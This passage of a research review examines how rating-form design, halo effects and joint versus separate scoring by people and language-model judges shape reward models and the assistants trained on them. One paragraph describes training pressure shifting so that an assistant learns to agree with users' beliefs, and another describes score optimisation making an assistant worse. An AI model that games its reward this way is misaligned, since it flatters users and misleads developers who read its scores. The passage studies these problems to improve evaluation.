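Ghafouri and colleagues have more direct evidence from PRISM, a 2024 dataset of people's scores for chatbot answers. They found 44 cases in which a person scored the same answer from the same model at least 15 points apart. One rater saw "Hi there! How can I help you today?" in reply to "Hello" three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100. Such swings are hard to explain as a considered change of mind. But the researchers selected these cases because the scores differed, so the cases do not show how common such swings are. Their estimates of inconsistency across similar prompts also vary widely. One table classes 20% of 683 pairs as inconsistent and another classes 55% of 43,933 pairs as inconsistent, although both give the same similarity threshold.

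In PluriHarms, where no prompt appeared twice, the researchers compared prompts that they judged to make the same request in different words. The results resemble the difference between individual and shared halo. For two questions about finding weaknesses in an app, 22% of raters scored the two more than 30 points apart, but the averages were almost equal, at 48.2 and 49.3, because increases and decreases cancelled out. For two requests to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls, 24% of raters had a gap that large, and the averages were 79.6 and 64.7. More raters would not remove this kind of difference, because the wording tended to move people's scores in the same direction.

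That difference is an error only if the requests were equivalent. The version with the higher average asked for steps to increase reactivity rapidly while ignoring alarms, and the other asked for a plan to maximise power while suppressing automatic shutdown. One researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, and raters may reasonably have disagreed.

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend that developers repeat 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between. They estimate that repeating 5% would add $250 to a $5,000 project. They also suggest including reworded items, but warn that neither check can detect raters who interpret a criterion differently from others but do so consistently. Repeating identical answers also can't detect a steady halo effect. To detect one, a developer could show the same rater a friendly and a neutral version of an answer in different sessions,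 with the facts unchanged, and ask about accuracy both times. The developer could include some unaltered repeats for comparison.

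## Effects on reward models and trained systems

Training a model on many ratings largely averages out their noise, but not the errors that raters share. If a change to the rating form mostly affects noise, it can therefore alter the ratings noticeably but have little effect on the trained model.

### Five layouts and five classifiers

The most direct test comes from the hate speech experiment whose data Beck and colleagues later used to study order effects. For *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern and colleagues randomly assigned 917 people to five layouts for labelling tweets. Three were the single screen, where people could tick both labels, and the two orders of separate passes described earlier. The other two showed each tweet on two consecutive screens, one for each label, and differed in which label came first. In each layout, three people labelled each of 3,000 tweets.

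The researchers then trained a separate set of BERT classifiers on the labels from each layout, using 2,250 tweets for training and 750 for testing. BERT is an early language model with about 110 million parameters. The classifiers sort posts and do not write answers, so the experiment does not test assistants directly. But reward models also learn to predict human judgements from text, and the layout of a rating form could affect them in a similar way.

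Each accuracy figure below is the average of the classifier's accuracy on tweets with the label and its accuracy on tweets without it, so guessing would give 50%. The test labels came from all five layouts.

| Layout | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech | Classifier accuracy, offensive | Classifier accuracy, hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One screen | 51.6% | 26.8% | 77.2% | 69.0% |
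| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% | 79.2% | 70.4% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive first | 58.5% | 28.2% | 80.2% | 68.1% |
| Two passes, hate speech first | 54.4% | 33.5% | 79.7% | 70.1% |
| Two passes, offensive first | 59.0% | 31.8% | 79.4% | 69.6% |

The layouts changed the label rates by up to 7.4 percentage points, but the classifiers' accuracy by no more than 3. When tested on each layout's labels separately, classifiers did no better on labels from the layout they were trained on than on labels from the others. The layout used for the test labels often affected performance more than the layout used for the training labels. Classifiers of offensive language, for instance, did worse than average when the test labels came from the single-screen layout. A developer who changes the layout between two evaluations could therefore mistake the layout's effect for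 a change in the model.

Comparing the classifiers with each other shows more clearly which differences between layouts remained after training. For offensive language, the majority labels from the single screen agreed with those from the other four layouts at 0.65 on average (Krippendorff's alpha), while the other four agreed among themselves at 0.72. For the classifiers' predictions, the same averages were 0.71 and 0.88. Training evidently removed much of the disagreement among the other four layouts, but the single-screen classifier still agreed less with the rest. For hate speech, the single-screen classifier agreed with the others at least as well as they agreed with each other. The experiment lacks a useful baseline, a pair of classifiers trained on two different groups' labels from the same layout.

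The experiment did not measure a halo effect, because it varied the screen and the timing but had the same person judge both labels in every layout. Kern and colleagues suggest that people using the single screen may have ticked one box and moved on, or paid too much attention to the difference between the two labels. Either habit would make the two judgements less alike, whereas a halo effect would make them more alike. The experiment also had no outside standard for checking the labels, and the researchers do not claim that any layout gave more correct ones.

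### Intended and unintended features

Reward models are harder to inspect, because a single score doesn't reveal what raised it. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, estimate how much different features of a text contribute to the score. They distinguish target features, which developers want the reward model to learn, from spoiler features, which it may pick up by accident. They had GPT-4 Turbo label the texts in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset for two target features, helpfulness and harmlessness, and 17 spoilers, such as eloquence and positive sentiment. They then fitted a regression:

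score = constant for the prompt + sum of (imprint × feature present) + error

The imprint is the number of points a feature adds when the prompt and the other features stay the same. Revel and colleagues compared two open reward models from the OpenAssistant project. The earlier one was trained on three datasets, and the later one on those three plus Anthropic's data.

The imprint of harmlessness rose from −0.85 in the earlier model to 2.09 in the later one, on a scale from about −8.5 to 6.2. The imprint of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. The later model still gives eloquent answers extra points, but the Anthropic comparisons can't be the only source of this, since the earlier model gave them more. Eloquent answers may deserve some of the extra points, because GPT-4 labelled each answer only as helpful or not, and the eloquent answers it called helpful may have been more helpful than the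 others.

The labels are another weakness. If GPT-4 was more likely to call an answer helpful when it was eloquent, part of the effect of eloquence would appear in the regression as an effect of helpfulness. Revel and colleagues acknowledge that some labels changed when a different language model did the labelling.

The later reward model gave the rejected answer a higher score than the chosen one in 26% of the pairs, although it had trained on this dataset. Some of the human choices were probably wrong, as Yeh and colleagues' audit of the same data suggests, so these disagreements are not necessarily all failures of training. GPT-4's labels also favoured the chosen answer in 86% of pairs where both reward models matched the human choice, but in only 34% where neither did. These percentages must exclude the 73% of pairs in which GPT-4's labels favoured neither answer. The lower agreement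 could also reflect a preference that all three models share rather than raters' mistakes.

To test the influence of style more directly, the researchers had another language model rewrite about 1,600 pairs in a different tone. They analysed only pairs whose helpfulness and harmlessness labels stayed the same. The reward model agreed with the human choice on 74% of pairs before the rewrite and 71% after. Only changes in sentiment had a statistically reliable effect. The odds of a new mismatch rose by 13% when the chosen answer became less positive, and by 12% when the rejected one became more positive. These effects are small, since if 10% of pairs would have become mismatched anyway, a 13% rise in the odds would bring that share to 11.2%.

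Rewriting can also change more than the tone. *BiasReducer* (2026), which describes a method for correcting reward models, warns that controlled rewrites can introduce systematic changes unrelated to the intended feature. For some features, the method compares each rewrite with a control rewrite to subtract the effects of rewriting itself.

### Where a bias entered

Even a perfect rewrite would not show whether the later model's sensitivity to positive wording came from the raters. Researchers could test this by showing people the original and rewritten pairs. If their choices also changed, the bias was probably in the ratings. If not, the model may have learned that positive wording tends to accompany answers people choose for other reasons. A better rating form would not remove that bias, but training pairs in which tone varies independently of quality might.

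Training the assistant can add further distortion. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites research in which a language model, told to prefer longer answers, reproduced 57.1% of people's choices on the comparison website Chatbot Arena and 57.7% of those in the PRISM dataset. In the Bradley-Terry formula, 57.1% corresponds to a score gap of only 0.29, and longer answers may sometimes deserve the higher score. But the paper also cites evidence that RLHF greatly amplifies a slight preference for length. Training can lengthen nearly every answer if extra length raises the score at all, even though the raters' preference for length changed only a few choices in a hundred.

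The paper also argues that when a reward model relies on several such features, correcting one shifts training pressure to others. An assistant that is no longer rewarded for long answers may learn to agree with users' beliefs instead. Someone testing whether a new rating form has improved an assistant would therefore need to check for faults besides the one the form was meant to fix.

### Reward models with one output per criterion

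Some reward models score each criterion separately, so a developer might hope that style won't affect the accuracy score. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes ArmoRM, which has 19 outputs trained on ratings from eight datasets. People supplied the ratings for some outputs, and GPT-4 supplied them for others. A small second network uses the prompt to weight each output in the final score, so safety can count for more when someone asks about weapons than when someone asks for help with algebra.

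Most of the outputs turned out to correlate strongly with the one for verbosity. Wang and colleagues therefore subtract a multiple of the verbosity score from each:

adjusted score = original score − λ × verbosity score

The value of λ for each output is chosen so that the adjusted score does not correlate with verbosity on a reference dataset. This removes any real relationship between the score and verbosity along with any halo effect. If thorough answers are more helpful, an adjusted helpfulness score will underrate them.

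Correlations between the outputs can come from the reward model itself rather than the raters. Wang and colleagues froze a reward model that had already learned overall preferences and made each output a different weighted sum of its internal features. In the extreme case, if the frozen model represented only how good an answer seems in general, every output would be a multiple of that one feature, and all of them would correlate perfectly. This would happen even if different people had rated each criterion without any halo effect.

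ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, compared with 83.6 for the model it started from. This comparison covers only the final combined score, and it can't isolate the value of separate criteria because ArmoRM also had additional training data and the verbosity correction. The model's information page, RLHFlow's *ArmoRM Llama3 8B v0.1*, lists the names of its outputs, but a name shows only which ratings an output was trained to predict.

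A test of whether an output measures what its name suggests can mislead if it pools different tasks. Suppose an auditor takes 800 of Anthropic's comparisons, half for helpfulness and half for harmlessness, and counts how often the helpfulness output scores the chosen answer higher. It might do so in 70% of the helpfulness comparisons but only 30% of the harmlessness ones, where the chosen answer is often a refusal. The overall rate would be 50%, making a useful output appear worthless. Chance can also move a rate based on 800 pairs by about 3.5 percentage points in either direction. Among 19 outputs that measured nothing, about one would be expected to pass the usual 5% significance test.

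A better test would use pairs that differ greatly on one criterion and hardly at all on the others, but it is difficult to find enough of them. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) describes HelpSteer2, with 20,000 samples, as one of the few high-quality datasets in which people rated several criteria. Such ratings may contain a halo effect, so an audit of a reward model's accuracy score would also need to fact-check the responses.

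### The nearest experiments

No published experiment seems to have trained reward models or assistants on joint and separate ratings of the same answers. Ji and colleagues compared the use of overall preferences with the use of separate ones, but they also changed the training algorithm. Several other studies change how raters work and then measure the effect on a trained model.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that adding human choices between pairs of answers improved a reward model by 0.4 points when annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, and by 3.2 points when they could also use search engines and leading language models. The annotators labelled different comparisons under each method, and reward models trained on these sets differed by up to 0.6 points in a preliminary check, so the 0.4-point gain could be due to chance. The larger gain suggests that helping raters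 check facts may be worthwhile, but it may also reflect the language models' advice, which Schroeder and colleagues found can sway raters strongly.

In *AIR* (2025), He, Zhang and colleagues trained six versions of an assistant, using the same prompts and number of answer pairs but different instructions for a language-model rater. Scoring one answer at a time for general quality, the simplest method, produced an average of 43.5 on five benchmarks. Scoring two answers together produced 41.5, and adding detailed guidelines and explanations lowered this to 40.3. The untrained starting model scored 34.0. The rating procedure can therefore affect an assistant's behaviour, but all six versions used overall scores, so the study did not compare rating criteria jointly with rating them separately.

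Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, studied people in a much simpler setting with a known correct answer. Participants compared two routes of a vehicle on a grid, where each move lost a point, a coin earned one and reaching the goal earned 50. The researchers tried to make people judge a route by the points collected along it, or by how good the driver's decisions were. Training brought participants' choices close to the intended rule. Changing only the wording of the question had a reliable effect in some cases but not all. The effect of training disappeared when participants had to apply a rule to a new kind of task, and the researchers attributed this to fatigue. Because they had set the points, they could compare a reward function learned from people's choices with the true one.

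*PrivacyAlign* (2026), a newer dataset, would allow part of the missing comparison without new ratings. Its annotators chose between two answers and marked whether each one leaked sensitive information or left out something relevant. Two to six people judged each prompt in the training data, so researchers could check whether a person's preference matches that person's own leak labels better than it matches another annotator's. The difference would include both individual halo and honest disagreement about what counts as a leak.

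### The missing experiment

A direct test would start with one set of answers and randomly assign raters to a joint form or to a single criterion. Separate rating costs more: at Ito and Kashima's prices for five criteria, $10,000 buys 200,000 joint forms or 100,000 full sets of separate marks. A developer could compare these two groups to decide which method to buy. A third group with only 100,000 joint forms would show how much of the difference came from the form and how much from the number of ratings.

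The researchers would then train a reward model on each set of accuracy marks, with the same starting model and algorithm, and use each reward model to train a copy of the same assistant. Several groups of raters should use each method, since one unusual group could otherwise decide the result, but this multiplies the training runs. Expense limited *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) to nine reward models. The study used each one to score 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, trained an assistant with it, and had people vote on the results.

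Fact-checkers should check claims in isolation, both from held-out answers that the reward models score and from new answers by the trained assistants. Votes would be the wrong test, because voters may be impressed by the same tone as the raters. The held-out answers should include confident false ones and cautious true ones. The new answers need checking because optimising a score contaminated by halo effects can make an assistant worse, even when the score picks well among existing answers. Checking assistants at several points during training would show when this begins.

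The earlier calculations suggest that, with enough raters, the two reward models will differ mainly if separate rating changes the impression raters share. If both models overrate confident false answers equally, separate rating has not reduced the shared halo, and the money would be better spent on fact-checking.

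## Joint and separate rating by language models

Developers use language models to produce some of the ratings that train assistants and many of those that test them. These models also allow a cleaner test of separate rating than people do. Someone who rates an answer's accuracy on Monday and its helpfulness on Friday may still remember the first score, but a language model keeps nothing from one call (a single request and its reply) to the next unless the new prompt includes it. If a model scores accuracy in one call and helpfulness in a fresh one, the first score cannot affect the second, so any remaining halo must come from the answer or the model itself.

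### Several scores in one reply

When a language model gives several scores in one reply, the first score is part of the text from which it predicts the second.

*Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara, 2024) studied this using computer-written news summaries that experts had already rated. GPT-4 scored each summary from 1 to 10 for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, in that order and in a single reply. Consistency here means agreement with the facts in the news article, so a well-organised summary can still be inconsistent.

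GPT-4's scores for coherence and consistency correlated at 0.979, while the experts' scores correlated at 0.315. The experts' figure may understate the true link, because they rated most summaries as highly consistent and a narrow range of scores tends to lower a correlation. But GPT-4's coherence scores account for 96% of the variation in its consistency scores, so the second score gives a developer almost no new information.

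Stureborg and colleagues attribute this to anchoring on the earlier scores. The correlation alone doesn't prove it, because GPT-4 might give a summary similar scores on all four qualities even in separate calls. The researchers got better evidence from a second experiment, in which they moved coherence to different positions in the list and measured how well GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores matched the experts' ranking. The rank correlation was 0.400 when coherence came first, 0.391 second, 0.359 third and 0.368 fourth. Scoring other qualities first therefore seems to have made the coherence scores slightly less accurate, at least in this weaker model. The researchers recommend asking for one criterion per call.

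A researcher could test this more directly by starting the model's reply with a coherence score of either 3 or 9 for the same summary, then comparing the consistency scores the model goes on to give. Because the summary is the same, the difference would measure the effect of the earlier score. This would be hard to do with people, who might notice that they had not given the first score.

### Separate prompts with GPT-5

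*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) compared joint and separate prompts. Four OpenAI models scored one description of a new business from 0 to 100 on ten criteria, such as its team, financials and viability. Each model did this 30 times with a separate prompt for each criterion and 30 times with one joint prompt. The researchers then changed the order of the criteria in the joint prompt and collected another 30 sets of scores.

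The table counts the criteria on which scores changed reliably. The shift is the average distance scores would have to move to turn one set into the other, averaged over the ten criteria.

| Model | Criteria changed, separate or joint | Average shift | Criteria changed, new order | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 8 of 10 | 4.3 points | 5 of 10 | 1.9 points |
| GPT-5-mini | 9 of 10 | 5.0 points | 4 of 10 | 2.2 points |
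| GPT-4o | 9 of 10 | 6.4 points | 10 of 10 | 6.8 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 of 10 | 3.5 points | 10 of 10 | 6.9 points |

For the two GPT-4o models, changing the order moved the scores at least as much as splitting the prompt did, as one would expect if earlier scores anchor later ones. The GPT-5 models were much less sensitive to the one new order the researchers tried, but splitting the prompt still moved their scores by four or five points, so something besides the earlier scores may be involved. A joint prompt also shows the model the other criteria. "Execution plan" may mean something narrower when "team" and "financials" have their own lines, just as "quality" may have changed meaning on *RankME*'s joint form. Researchers could test this by listing all ten criteria but asking for only one score.

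The experiment does not measure halo, because that requires scores for many texts, and Camuffo and colleagues used only one. They also had no correct scores to compare against, so the shifts do not show which kind of prompt was more accurate.

### What a fresh prompt leaves in place

*LLM Judges as Raters* comes closer to measuring how much halo a fresh prompt removes. It measures halo as the correlation between traits that remains after controlling for writing quality. This correlation roughly halved when language models graded each trait of an essay in a separate call. The result is exploratory, and some of the drop may be due to noise, because random variation is unrelated across calls. The remaining correlation cannot come from the model seeing its earlier marks.

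Part of the halo effect may come from how models judge unfamiliar facts. When Stureborg and colleagues removed the news article from the prompt, GPT-3.5-Turbo's consistency scores still correlated with the experts' scores at 0.167, compared with 0.250 when it had the article. A reader can seldom tell from a summary alone whether it matches an article, so the model was probably relying on other features that tend to accompany accuracy. Dion's students similarly judged strangers' personalities from photographs.

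On all four criteria, the summaries GPT-4 rated highest also had more predictable wording than those the experts rated highest. The more predictable summaries may have been better in other ways. But if a model does favour predictable wording, it will do so even when each criterion is rated in a separate prompt, and its scores for different criteria will rise together.

A seemingly irrelevant detail can have a similar effect even when the prompt contains only one question, so that no earlier score can influence the answer. Camuffo and colleagues asked a model which of two businesses was more likely to succeed, with an added sentence naming a backer of one of them. Naming Peter Thiel or Elon Musk changed the result by 12 to 13 percentage points compared with naming an unknown person. This is not a clear case of halo, because a business with a rich and famous backer may really be more likely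 to succeed.

The largest collection of separate ratings comes from *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), in which 21 language models compared 50,013 pairs of answers on 87 attributes, including clarity, correctness and level of detail. Each call covered one attribute, and the models saw each pair in both orders, for a total of 182.7 million calls. The models also chose the better answer overall.

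Cao and colleagues left out two models that strongly favoured answers in one position, and counted an attribute judgement only if the model picked the same answer in both orders. Two models agreed on 91.9% of attribute judgements when they preferred the same answer overall, and on 85.9% when they preferred different answers. The researchers conclude that models mostly identify the same qualities in an answer but weight them differently. Even when two models could be compared on at least 20 attributes and agreed on all of them, they preferred different answers overall 14.5% of the time.

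If each model's overall preference had strongly influenced all its attribute judgements, models with opposite preferences should have disagreed more often than this. But the average includes attributes such as verbosity, which are easy to see and leave little room for a halo effect. On factual accuracy, models with opposite preferences agreed only 64.2% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A halo effect would produce this pattern if each model judged its preferred answer to be more accurate, but so would real disagreement about the facts, which would often lead models to prefer different answers. Cao and colleagues asked about each attribute separately, so the agreement rates also don't show what effect a joint prompt would have had.

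Separate judgements also let a developer choose how much each attribute counts without rerunning the models. When Cao and colleagues fitted new weights to reference labels from each data source, the models' average agreement with held-out labels rose from 66.5% to 72.0%.

### Accuracy and cost of checking rubrics item by item

Many developers now have models check answers against a rubric, a list of things that a good answer should do or avoid. The model may assess these criteria separately or together. *Autorubric* (2026), a software framework for such checks, by default gives the model a prompt covering a single criterion, with an instruction to evaluate it independently. *CoCA* (2026), a paper on training models with rubrics, has the grading model assess all the criteria in one call.

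Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tried joint and separate rating with three recent models. The models made 5,003 judgements about 1,021 texts, including chatbot answers, dialogues and essays by language learners, and the researchers compared the judgements with human labels. A positive number in the table means that the model was more accurate when it read the whole rubric at once.

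| Model | Accuracy change, all texts | Accuracy change, without learner essays | Cost, one item per call | Cost, whole rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +1.5 points | −0.5 points | $1.84 | $1.01 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +1.4 points | −0.7 points | $20.59 | $11.52 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +0.3 points | +1.2 points | $4.18 | $3.40 |

Separate calls gave no general gain in accuracy. Across 27 comparisons, each of one model on one dataset, only four differences were statistically distinguishable from zero. Two favoured separate calls and two favoured giving the model the whole rubric. The whole rubric raised Luna's and Gemini's accuracy on the learner essays by about six points, but this may partly reflect milder marking. Both models marked the essays too low in separate calls and came closer to the human average with the whole rubric. Luna's accuracy rose from 13.2% to 30.6% on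 syntax but fell from 44.6% to 32.6% on cohesion.

The separate method needed 4.9 times as many calls but cost only 1.2 to 1.8 times as much. Most of the cost comes from the model's output, including its reasoning, and the model has to work through every criterion under either method. For five criteria, separate marks from Ito and Kashima's human workers cost twice as much as joint marks. Rao and Callison-Burch put the criterion before the text being rated in each prompt, so Luna's discount for repeated prompt openings almost never covered that text. Putting the text first would probably extend the discount to it, which may make separate rating by models cheaper still.

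In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) found that separate calls lowered models' scores under some conditions. Twelve models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. The researchers scored the models' verdicts against human choices on a scale from 0 to 100 that gives equal weight to the three possible verdicts: first answer, second answer or tie. Separate calls lowered the average score by 0.2 points when the models gave only a verdict and by 3.0 points when they had to explain each verdict first. With explanations, all twelve models did worse in separate calls.

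The explanations were about twice as long in separate calls. Human annotators had rated 72% of the truthfulness comparisons as ties, and a model that writes at length about truthfulness may find a trivial difference and pick a winner. This would fit the finding that adding explanations to separate calls reduced agreement most on truthfulness.

The human ratings used as the standard may also favour joint calls. In *PRIMEAPE*, one annotator judged each pair on all five criteria in one sitting. If a pleasant style influenced all of that person's choices, a model with the same halo would match them better than a model that judged each quality correctly. Rao and Callison-Burch point to a similar problem in HelpSteer2, one of their datasets, where human ratings of correctness and helpfulness correlated at 0.94. Even so, Gemini's accuracy on HelpSteer2 was 4.5 points higher with separate calls.

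A standard that does not depend on raters' impressions would settle whether joint or separate rating is better. Wu and Aji had such a standard because they knew which answers contained deliberate errors. In their experiment, GPT-4 judged accuracy better when asked about it in a separate prompt. They tested only one model, from 2023, on only 40 questions, so the experiment is worth repeating with current models.

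### Why separate calls are not separate raters

When one person rates accuracy and another rates helpfulness, their separate halos do not make the two scores rise and fall together, but two calls to the same model share the same halo. In the earlier example with a true correlation of 0.20, joint rating gave 0.35, and separate rating by two people with unrelated impressions gave 0.10. If a model's impression comes entirely from reading the answer, two fresh calls would still give 0.35. The model has no memory of its first score, but its errors on one criterion help to predict its errors on the other, so the two judgements are not independent.

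Asking a model the same question repeatedly has the same limit. Suppose that 80% of the variance in a model's errors comes from biases that recur in every call and 20% from chance. By the effective-number formula, ten calls are then equivalent to 10/(1 + 9 × 0.8), or 1.2 independent ratings, and no number of calls can exceed the equivalent of 1.25. *LLM Judges as Raters* found that averaging repeated calls quickly made essay scores stable but not more accurate. Some models graded up to 219 points more harshly than others on a 1,000-point scale, and repeating the calls cannot correct a model that is consistently too harsh.

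Developers can have a different model rate each criterion, which removes biases specific to one model but not those that models share. In *PRIMEAPE*, when one of the five best models was wrong about a comparison, another of the five was also wrong 69% of the time, compared with 38% across all comparisons. Choosing models from different companies may not help much, because models from the same family agreed only slightly more than other pairs did (average kappas of 0.30 and 0.29).

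Different kinds of models can make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch also tested Jev, which reads a whole rubric and returns probabilities instead of writing text. On Jev's most confident errors on graded scales, the three language models, answering in separate calls, gave the same wrong answer as Jev 96.0% of the time. Independent errors would have matched about 50% of the time. The figure was almost the same when the language models read the whole rubric at once. Human raters had disagreed on many of these cases, so some of the supposed errors may be defensible.

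Experiments with language models can show that an earlier score can distort a later one, which is a reason to keep human raters from seeing or recalling their earlier scores. The effect may differ in size for people, because they do not produce a score by continuing a text that contains the previous one. People also get tired and skim, so asking a single question might focus their attention more than a model's. Because every call uses the same model, these experiments cannot show how much a developer would gain from giving each criterion to a different person.
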